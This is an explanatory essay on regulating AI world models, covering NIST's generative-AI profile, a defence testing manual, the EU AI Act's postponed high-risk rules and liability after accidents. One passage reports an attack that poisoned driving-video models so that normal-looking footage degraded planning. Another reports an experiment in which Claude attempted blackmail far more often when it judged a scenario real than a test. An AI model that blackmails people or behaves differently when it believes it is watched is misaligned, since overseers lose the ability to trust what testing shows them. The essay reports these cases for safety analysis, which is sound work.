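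NIST AI 600-1, the generative-AI profile in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), is voluntary and covers models that generate synthetic content such as text, images and video. Genie 4 fits that description, but V-JEPA 2-AC doesn't fit it well because it plans without producing any picture. Tran matches three of the profile's twelve risks to world models: data privacy, information security and components from outside suppliers. A fourth, "confabulation", nearly matches too, but NIST defines it as false content that may mislead users, and a robot that acts on a false prediction can hurt someone without misleading anybody.

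The defence manual's text only partly supports Tran's complaint that it doesn't require anyone to validate the simulated world in which a system trained. Simulations that supplement live tests must be formally validated, with a focus on how faithfully they represent the system's performance and its environment, and these simulations can include environments that developers use. The manual also requires documentation of the quality and limitations of training data, which may be synthetic. Testers must keep an independent test set that developers never see. This protects well against circular testing unless the testers fill the set with synthetic data from the same world model, which the manual doesn't rule out.

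A larger gap is that the manual, on its first page of rules, excludes "reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI" until test procedures for them mature. That leaves out Dreamer and Genie 4, and probably V-JEPA 2-AC. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers systems that act with little or no human operation, but it is guidance for testing during development.

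Civilian regulators work product by product. The US Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft design before airlines can fly it, and the Food and Drug Administration reviews higher-risk medical devices before sale. American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the road-safety regulator mostly acts afterwards, through defect investigations and recalls. All three agencies would have authority over a world model inside a product they regulate. They have less authority over one that stays on a developer's computers and is only used to train or test the product. None of them regulates a household robot that isn't a medical device.

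The EU's AI Act looks like the broadest of these laws, but most of its relevant duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A type of system that reaches the market before its date can stay on sale without meeting the requirements unless its design changes significantly. Much will therefore depend on whether authorities count retraining as a significant design change.

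It is unclear how the Act would treat the arm with the cup. AI in a product can count as high-risk if it is a "safety component", meaning that it is intended to reduce risks or that its failure endangers people. Moving cups isn't a safety purpose, but the second ground may apply because a bad prediction could drive the arm into someone. But the arm is also a machine, and the same amendment took machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime. The European Commission must instead write matching requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that the effect depends on what those requirements contain. Aviation also keeps its own system. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the amendment adds a paragraph to each of seven articles of aviation law, requiring the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into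 account when it writes new rules for AI safety components.

The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, which already apply. The European Commission's *General FAQ* summarises the guidelines, which aren't legally binding, for deciding which models qualify. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Genie 4 probably qualifies if its training was large enough. A model that outputs only latent states doesn't meet the second condition, however large it is, but the Commission can still include it if it performs a wide range of tasks.

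### Checks before use and after it

Tran expects regulation to shift towards monitoring, recall and liability if tests before deployment work less well on world models. Stanford Law School's checklist puts validation first, on the grounds that an error in a learned environment can spread unnoticed. Which approach is better depends on how often a fault causes harm and how bad the first accident is.

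If 10,000 cars run the same model and each drives 50 kilometres a day, together they cover 500,000 kilometres a day. Suppose investigators need five crashes to recognise a pattern and the company then needs 30 days to fix the fault. A fault that causes a crash every million kilometres produces one every two days, so investigators recognise it after 10 days, and about 20 crashes happen before the fix. A fault that causes a crash every 100 million kilometres takes about 1,000 days to cause five. By then the company has probably replaced the software several times, and nobody may ever connect the crashes.

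| Harm | Test before use | Monitoring during use | Recall or liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car brakes too late on wet roads | Catches it, given a real wet track | May reveal long stops before a crash | Protects later victims only |
| A robot's camera slowly degrades | Misses it, because the camera was new | Catches it if someone tracks the errors | May compensate the injured |
| A plant controller causes an explosion | Best chance to prevent it | Helps only if it can shut the plant down in time | Too late |
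| A home robot infers a family's routines | Catches it if someone inspects what it stores | Easy to miss, because nothing breaks | The family may never find out |

Monitoring requires explicit assumptions to check against the world. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, explains that engineers who argue that a vehicle is safe rely on assumptions about visibility, sensors and road conditions, which world models typically don't represent explicitly. The engineers therefore have to write these assumptions down separately, for example "road friction is at least 0.3", and give the car a way to detect when one fails. Similarly, under the defence manual, testers are to support automatic alerts and disengagement for fielded systems, and a way to return them to an earlier version or a safer mode.

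Tests before use can also miss problems. Tran describes a February 2026 attack on world models that generate driving video. Researchers altered the spatial data the models rely on, and evaluators judged the targeted attack successful in up to 55% of cases. The videos still looked normal, but driving systems trained on them planned about 20% worse. A reviewer who only watched the footage would have approved it, though a test on clean, independent data could have caught the drop in planning performance.

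A capable system might also recognise that it is being tested. In an Anthropic experiment that Tran cites, Claude attempted blackmail in 55.1% of runs where it concluded that the scenario was real and in 6.5% of runs where it concluded that the scenario was a test. Tran suggests that a better model of the physical world could help an agent notice that it is in a simulator. This worry seems remote for V-JEPA 2-AC, whose only goal is to match a photograph, but more serious for robots that combine a world model with a language model.

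After an accident, a court has to decide who was responsible. Zhang and colleagues suggest asking whether the deployer used the system outside the setting it was tested in, whether the operator had enough information to override it, and whether the hardware maker chose sensors the model couldn't handle. A court can answer all three questions without interpreting a latent state, so it can still assign liability when the model is opaque. But opacity makes it harder to show that the model itself was defective, and an injured person will rarely have the access or money to try.

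### Rules for the use or for the model

Many regulators would object to special rules for world models. A road authority can measure a car's stopping distance without knowing what computes the braking, and medicines regulators approve drugs on trial results even when nobody fully understands how the drugs work. A law aimed at world models would also cover a film studio's background generator, yet might miss Galaxea's G0.7, whose mistakes can injure someone, because it predicts video during training but not once deployed.

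Zhang and colleagues largely agree. They want safeguards to depend on where and how a model is used, because single networks increasingly combine rendering, simulation and planning, and developers could easily get around thresholds based on model type. Images from a concept art generator only have to look convincing, while a robot's planner needs repeated tests in varied real conditions.

Approving a product on its test results works best when the product stays the same and behaves predictably between test points. Brakes that stop a car well at 50 and at 70 kilometres an hour will almost certainly do so at 60. For a learned model, good results at two test points are weaker evidence of how it will behave between them, and an update can change its behaviour under all conditions at once. This is a reason to test learned models under more conditions and to repeat the tests after each update.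 A regulator can require both without a separate law for world models.

Rules based on how a system is used can still fail to cover a simulator, because the simulator itself is never used on a road. Stanford Law School's checklist addresses this by defining use broadly. It requires developers and deployers to validate a learned environment if the system's inferences control machinery, inform a safety decision, or serve as evidence for a certificate. Under the last condition, someone would have to check the model that understates skidding against a real wet road before anyone could cite its million successful test drives.
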